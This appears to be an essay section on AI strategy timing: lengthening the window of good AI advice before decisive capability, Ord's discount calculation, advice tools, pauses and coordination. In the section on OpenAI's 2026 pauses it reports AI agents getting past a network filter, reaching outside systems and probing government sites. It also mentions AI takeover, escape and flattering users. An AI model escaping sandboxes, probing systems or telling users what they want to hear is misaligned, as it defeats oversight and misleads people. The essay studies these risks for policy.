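Building trust in an AI advisor takes several steps that people can't do all at once. If its forecasts take six months to prove right or wrong, a one-year window has room for two rounds, and a six-year window has room for twelve. Researchers can test thousands of forecasts in each round, but if the first round reveals a serious flaw, the one-year window leaves only one more round to check whether they have fixed it.

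Voters also need time to replace leaders who use AI badly. A one-year window that starts on a random date has a one in four chance of including an American presidential election. A six-year window always includes at least one, and half the time it includes two.

Checking takes human time even without an experiment. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but DeBardeleben points out that mathematicians now have to review and correct the manuscripts and absorb the results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Strategic advice will be even harder to check than mathematical results.

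### Questions that can wait for better AI

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that if AI will soon make analysis abundant, AI strategy researchers could concentrate for now on questions that can't wait. They already have more open questions than they have time for. Once society can do a hundred times as much strategic research, or reaches threshold B, today's work on most questions will be a tiny part of the total. That work will matter much less unless it informs a decision made before then or makes AI help arrive sooner.

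They recommend assuming that questions about the later stages of AI can wait, then making exceptions where there is a reason. Being important and neglected isn't a good enough reason, because a question can be both and still be much easier to answer later. Their examples include:

| Area | Can wait | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead to better ones |
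| AI safety | Plans for aligning superintelligence in a world otherwise like today's | Risks from earlier AI, including plausible but worthless research |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Defences against nearer-term coups, and coalitions to resist later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Basic concepts and some early scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI will be able to make deals before people need them |
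| AI welfare | How companies should respond to an AI's reports about itself | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want people to work out now which checks and balances will fail as AI takes on a larger role, because governments need to repair them first. They favour work on basic concepts because AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. Better concepts could then help people use a large amount of AI labour. Even for questions that can wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt in case AI help doesn't arrive as expected.

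In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord made a related case for waiting that didn't rely on AI labour. He argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people see distant dangers poorly, so someone might spend ten years on the wrong problem. He thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. But steering a field in a better direction, or recruiting people who will recruit others, could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also thought some research should start early because its many steps must be done in order, though he was less sure how early.

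Deferring also risks losing the opportunity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major agreements about outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Governments are also setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think governments will naturally leave the division of space until AI can advise them. Both views could be right if the coming agreements settle only how countries use the Moon and nearby asteroids, but even those rules could influence what comes later.

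Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no such reason to share, even if AI could by then design a much better agreement.

### Ord's calculation

Ord replied to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt that their argument would work if people knew which questions would later get a hundred times as much work. People don't know this, and the uncertainty greatly weakens the argument.

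He assumed that each extra piece of work is worth less the more work people have already done on the same question. If the total becomes a hundred times larger, an extra piece is worth about 1% as much. Let *p* be the chance that AI does all this work before anyone needs the answer. If it doesn't, today's work keeps its full value. On average, then,

*share of value kept = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.01 = 1 − 0.99p*

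With *p* at 50%, today's work keeps about half its value. At 90%, it keeps about a tenth.

Losing half the value often isn't enough to change what someone should do. Suppose a researcher would do three times as much good on a question about superintelligence as on a question about next year, before allowing for later AI work. If *p* is 50%, the superintelligence question is still worth about one and a half times as much. The researcher should switch to the question about next year only if *p* is above about 67%.

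The same reasoning gives a way to divide work between questions. Suppose three questions are equally important, and the chances that AI will make today's work on them redundant are zero, 50% and 90%. The work should be divided roughly in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, or about 62%, 31% and 6% of the total. A question that AI is likely to help with later should therefore get less work now, but still some. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt already recommended a little work on questions that can wait, but Ord's calculation supports considerably more.

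He gave several reasons why AI help might not come in time. An intelligence explosion might happen inside one company that doesn't use its AI for this research, or people outside the company might not have access to the tools. AI's engineering skill might improve long before its philosophical skill. And people might need the answer earlier than expected, because it takes time to spread an idea and win support for it. He found it hard to put *p* above 90% for more than a few questions.

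Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but doubted that it should be applied as a simple discount. If today's work matters only in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive, researchers should plan it for those worlds and ask how much they could achieve there. He expected such worlds to go worse in general but wasn't sure whether a researcher would have more or less influence in them. At a *p* of 90%, being twice as effective in those worlds would raise the value kept from about 11% to 21%, and being half as effective would lower it to about 6%. He also pointed out that people might be able to make AI help arrive in worlds where it otherwise wouldn't, which could be worth more than preparing to do without it.

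He thought *p* could exceed 90% for some questions. Before the Industrial Revolution, someone could reasonably have predicted that people would think much more about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Similarly, he expected that work on AI tools for strategic research would probably begin before AI's most radical effects, because such tools would be an obvious thing to build.

Ord agreed that planning for worlds without AI help was technically correct. He thought a researcher could easily imagine such a world while working on a project, but less easily when choosing between projects. He still doubted that many questions could get above 90%. The Moon comparison supports his caution in one respect, because nearly two centuries separated the early Industrial Revolution from the Moon landing. Strategic research on AI may have only a few years to grow, and there is more reason to expect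 a great deal of it eventually than by a particular date.

Ord's calculation allows for only a hundredfold increase or no help at all, and he wasn't sure how to relax this. Adding a middle case can lower the value of today's work a lot. With a 50% chance of a hundredfold increase, a 25% chance of a tenfold increase and a 25% chance of no help, today's work keeps about 28% of its value, compared with about half in his version. But AI help may fail for many questions at once, for instance if one company keeps its best models to itself, and someone who deferred ten questions could then be left without an answer to any of them.

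### How the odds differ between fast and gradual takeoff

AI can help with a question in time only if society reaches threshold B early enough for people to do the research and act on it. If society reaches B when AI takes over AI research, the earlier scenarios leave 6 to 17 months in a fast takeoff and 58 to 105 months in a gradual one. A question whose answer takes three months to put into practice could probably wait in either case, but one whose answer takes two years could wait only in a gradual takeoff.

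A fast takeoff also makes most of Ord's doubts more serious. The leading company has more reason to keep its AI working on the next model, outsiders have less time to get access, and ideas have less time to spread. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of making today's work on a question redundant in a fast takeoff and a 90% chance in a gradual one. Today's work then keeps 70% of its expected value in a fast takeoff and 10% in a gradual one, or 40% overall if the two are equally likely.

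Some work could lose its value by finishing too late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He gave a one in five chance that AI would transform the world within that time, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. His median date for that transformation was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects such as founding organisations and research fields, which can grow for many years.

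He wrote this before METR's report on Anthropic. If AI that matches top experts counts as transforming the world, a five-year book would keep at most 35 to 65% of its value under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. It would probably keep less, because the forecasts cover only the first of its five years.

The two risks affect different kinds of work. For example, a one-year research project on a late-stage question and a five-year effort to build an institution could both start at the end of 2026. The institution would be ready at the end of 2031, which is too late for a fast takeoff that starts in 2027 but before superintelligence in all three gradual scenarios. The institution depends mostly on trust and legal authority, so suppose there is only a 10% chance that AI will make it redundant.

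| Value kept | Fast takeoff from 2027 | Gradual takeoff | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year research project | 70% | 11% | 41% |
| Five-year institution | 0% | 90% | 45% |

If the chance of the fast takeoff rises to 70%, the research project keeps about 53% of its value and the institution 27%. The institution could still be the better choice if it would do more than twice as much good as the project when ready in time, or if its founders could get a smaller version working within a year.

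## Ways to lengthen the window, and what they risk

People can lengthen the window by getting good advice sooner or by delaying decisive AI capability. One organisation can build an advice tool without asking anyone's permission, but to delay decisive capability it usually has to persuade every other developer close to reaching it to slow down.

### Speeding up advice tools

Companies will probably build the most profitable AI tools soon after models are good enough, but may neglect tools that few customers would pay for. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes four ways to bring neglected tools forward:

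- Data: People can collect examples for AI to learn from, such as known mistakes in decision-making or researchers' working notes, and write tests that grade its answers.
- Tools built on existing models: Developers can add software, procedures or extra training that make a model better at one task.
- Reserved computing power: AI companies, governments and other funders can set some aside for advice and safety.
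- Early users: Developers can make tools easier to use and earn a good reputation, while institutions prepare to adopt them quickly.

Forethought expects gains of only weeks or a few months for the most profitable or fashionable tools, but many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or sell. It doesn't give a separate figure for each method. The invented timetable below shows how those months could be gained, starting on the day models become capable of good strategic research.

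| Step | Months without preparation | Months with preparation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting examples and writing tests | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Building the tool | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Getting enough computing power | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Winning users' trust | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 19 |

Suppose models reach this level when AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows 17 months later, as in the "fast" scenario. Preparation would then give a government 12 months to use the tool instead of none. In the "early but slow" scenario, preparation would increase that time from 34 months to 53.

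Some of this effort could be wasted. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that a company might have built the same tool anyway, that AI might soon build it for almost nothing, or that new models might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Datasets should stay useful through such changes better than software written for one model. Forethought also favours work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human participation. That makes recruiting early users a good investment, since more computing power can't make people trust a tool sooner.

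Reserving computing power could open the window earlier and close it later. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a company that moved a fifth of its automated researchers to strategy and safety, while running as many experiments as before, would slow its software progress by only about 6%. For every human researcher it had before automation, it would have six AI strategists, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

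But serving paying customers takes the same chips. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that OpenAI paused sales of new $200 subscriptions in September to save capacity for existing subscribers. A company is more likely to reserve chips during a takeoff if it publicly committed to a specific share beforehand.

### Whether better advisors bring danger closer

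An AI that can give a government good strategic advice might also be able to plan a takeover. Strategic ability could even be the last thing AI lacks before it becomes decisive. In that case, improving AI's judgment would make the window both open and close earlier.

The effect on the window depends on whether domination requires judgment. In an earlier example, good advice required AI's judgment to double twice, and domination required its technical skill to double five times, which took 30 months. In the last column below, domination also requires judgment to double four times.

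| Judgment doubles every | Good advice arrives after | Window if domination needs only technical skill | Window if it also needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 36 months | −6 months | 36 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months |

If AI needs only technical skill to dominate people, faster progress in its judgment always lengthens the window. If it also needs judgment, slow progress in judgment protects people, and doubling the rate of that progress from the slowest case halves the window. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

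Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, proposes improving AI's strategic ability, mainly for people who are fairly confident that near-human AI shares human goals. If it doesn't, better strategic ability could help it take over. He thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy, because the goal is clearer and AI can build on simpler strategic tasks.

Improving AI's judgment may also require making it more capable in general. In a comment on Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a reader pointed out that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and that there is little data on philosophy or long-range strategy. If AI can master those fields only by learning as efficiently as people do, the breakthrough that allowed this would improve its other abilities too, perhaps before anyone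 knows how to align it.

Tools built on existing models avoid this problem. One commenter on Dai's proposal expected strategic ability to improve along with general capability, but thought that trusted ways of checking AI's advice would need deliberate work. Funding tests and audits therefore seems safer than funding work to make AI a better strategist, and less likely to duplicate what companies will do anyway.

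The danger also differs between tools. Forethought expects negotiation tools to have little effect on the pace of AI progress. They might attract investment to AI, but they would draw talented people away from building stronger models. Tools that automate research in one field are riskier, because they may help automate research in others. A tool that brought good advice forward by six months and superintelligence forward by one month would still add five months to the window, but people who didn't use it would lose a month of preparation.

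### When to slow down

Suppose governments and AI companies are willing to hold AI back for only six months in total. Carlsmith argues that they may do best to save those months for the sweet spot, when AI can greatly help with safety but can't yet take over. If AI does three days of work for every human day, roughly the ratio OpenAI reported in August, a six-month pause gives each person 18 months of AI labour. At a hundred days of AI work per human day, it gives each person 50 years. If they waited until after the sweet spot, they would be working with AI that could already disempower humanity.

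The window from threshold A is already open, so a pause in training now would lengthen it by one day for each day the pause lasted. The windows from thresholds B and C might not lengthen, because the pause might delay good advice as much as decisive capability. It would still help if people used the time to build tools and earn trust.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to start slowing down earlier. Early restraint may not reduce how much restraint is possible later, because it could give people practice in forming coalitions, create the necessary inspection systems and make slowing down seem like a normal policy. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of developers who race towards danger and promise to slow down at the last second. *Stop AI Now* adds that company leaders may be unable to stop when they need to, perhaps because a dangerous AI has already escaped.

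An early pause wouldn't have to help much to be worthwhile. If a two-week pause now used up two of the 26 available weeks, raising the chance of the later pause from 50% to just over 54% would make up for the lost time. But the early pause could also lower that chance if people decided it had been pointless.

In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", which means giving people the ability to slow AI development if the evidence shows they must. Governments could prepare laws and inspections now and decide later when to use them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views.

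### Moving fast, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting may make developing it safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

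His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. The wait that gives them the longest expected life is

*best wait = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))*

where *p₀* is the risk that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone, *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk halves every year, *r* is 0.69. A negative answer means that waiting isn't worthwhile.

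| Risk today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Very slow progress can make it pointless, unless the risk is high.

In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom expects very rapid gains for weeks to months and fast gains for about another year, after which the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

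The model counts only the interests of people alive today, but Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, if people could carry it out well. He notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, a year's delay would need to cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whose interests count.

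Bostrom's advice to hurry first would lengthen the later part of the window by shortening the earlier part. Suppose AI automates research a year earlier than it otherwise would, and developers then pause for a year. Superintelligence would arrive on the same date, but people would have one more year with AI that can do strategic research and one less with weaker AI. If the pause never happened, the whole window would be a year shorter.

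The pause also has to cover the company's own research. A company that keeps its best model from the public but lets it design a successor does nothing to delay decisive capability.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might move AI work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or require so much enforcement that governments become more authoritarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban on large training runs, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ended. At the recent pace of growth in effective compute, the first training run after a one-year ban could use ten times as much as the last one before it. The ban might then delay superintelligence by much less than a year.

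### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter than the ones Bostrom and Carlsmith discuss. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause covered the company's largest planned run. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company had launched Astra by 11 September.

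The second pause began after an AI agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which those models used tools. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but the wider halt lasted only about six days.

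Both pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its safeguards but gave people little extra time with good advice. The second also stopped the company's best models from doing most kinds of useful work, including safety research that needed tools. The kind of pause Carlsmith has in mind would stop the training of stronger models while existing ones kept working on safety and strategy.

A company that pauses alone can delay decisive capability only if it is ahead:

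*delay = the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter*

If a company with a three-month lead paused for six months, it would delay decisive capability by three months and end up three months behind. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. OpenAI's pauses, which totaled about 25 days, may therefore not have delayed decisive capability.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

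### Whether rivals would wait

Carlsmith thinks winning a race to superintelligence could be fatal, so it may differ from an ordinary arms race, where a country gains from building more weapons whatever its rival does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose surviving as the winner is worth 1 to the country, and surviving under its rival is worth less. If the rival races, the country should race too, because winning is worth 0.5 on average and losing is worth less than 0.4. If the rival waits, racing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. Waiting is therefore better if the country values a shared future at more than about 0.56. Each side then has a good reason to wait if it expects the other to.

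Coordination fails if one side doesn't believe the danger is real. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But according to Condon, Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, and Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

### Advisors that recommend delay

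AI advisors could themselves lengthen the window if they warned against a dangerous takeoff and people listened. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, says this would require sound advice, well-founded trust and enough shared reasoning for people to trust what others' advisors tell them. He imagines most of the public learning from their advisors that an uncontrolled takeoff would harm them, and realising that nearly everyone else had heard the same. Governments might also use a shared analysis of the danger to find agreements that benefit all of them.

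Each of these requirements could fail. Goldhaber warns in a later essay that AI companies have a reason to train models not to raise concerns about AI development, and that models may tell users what they want to hear. Some groups might also follow cautious advisors while others race ahead. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of following advice to wait, there would be only a 33% chance that all five waited.

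Dai wants AI to help people arrange a pause rather than just refuse to work on its successors, because he expects companies to find it easy to stop such refusals. One commenter objected that many people already know that building superintelligence now is unwise, but can't coordinate the rest of the world. An advisor would therefore have to explain the danger and also help rivals find terms they could accept and ways to check that everyone was keeping to them.

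Sound advice might not favour delay. Goldhaber accepts this, and thinks building advisors to support a particular policy would destroy the trust that makes them useful. An advisor that counted only people alive today might recommend Bostrom's short pause, while one that gave more weight to future generations might recommend a longer one. AI can help estimate how quickly safety work is reducing the risk, but how much future people should count is a question for threshold C.

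### What still works in a fast takeoff

A software-driven takeoff may leave only 6 to 17 months between automated research and superintelligence, so most measures would have to be in place before the takeoff starts.

| Measure | Fast, software-driven takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Data, tests and tools | Help if they are ready beforehand | Help, though companies may build many of them anyway |
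| Early users | Help if they already trust the tools | Have years to test the tools |
| Reserved computing power | Helps if a company has already committed a share | Helps, but competes with other uses of scarce chips |
| A pause by the leading company | Adds up to a few months | Adds the same few months to a window of several years |
| National laws | Work only if already in force | Lawmakers have time to pass and correct them |
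| International agreement | Works only if inspections are ready | Countries have time to negotiate and build inspection systems |
| Advisors who recommend delay | Help only if rivals already trust them | Have time to build a public record |

Governments can slow a gradual takeoff by limiting the supply of new chips. Those limits wouldn't stop a software-driven takeoff, so inspectors would have to check what existing data centres were doing. Carlsmith expects AI labour to help less with restraint than with alignment research, because restraint depends heavily on human interests and institutions.

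A pause by the leading company is the only form of delay that needs no agreement or new law. A three-month pause would add 50% to the six months after automation in the "very fast" scenario, but only 5% to the 58 months in the "early but slow" scenario. The company would need to have a lead of at least three months and be willing to give it up.
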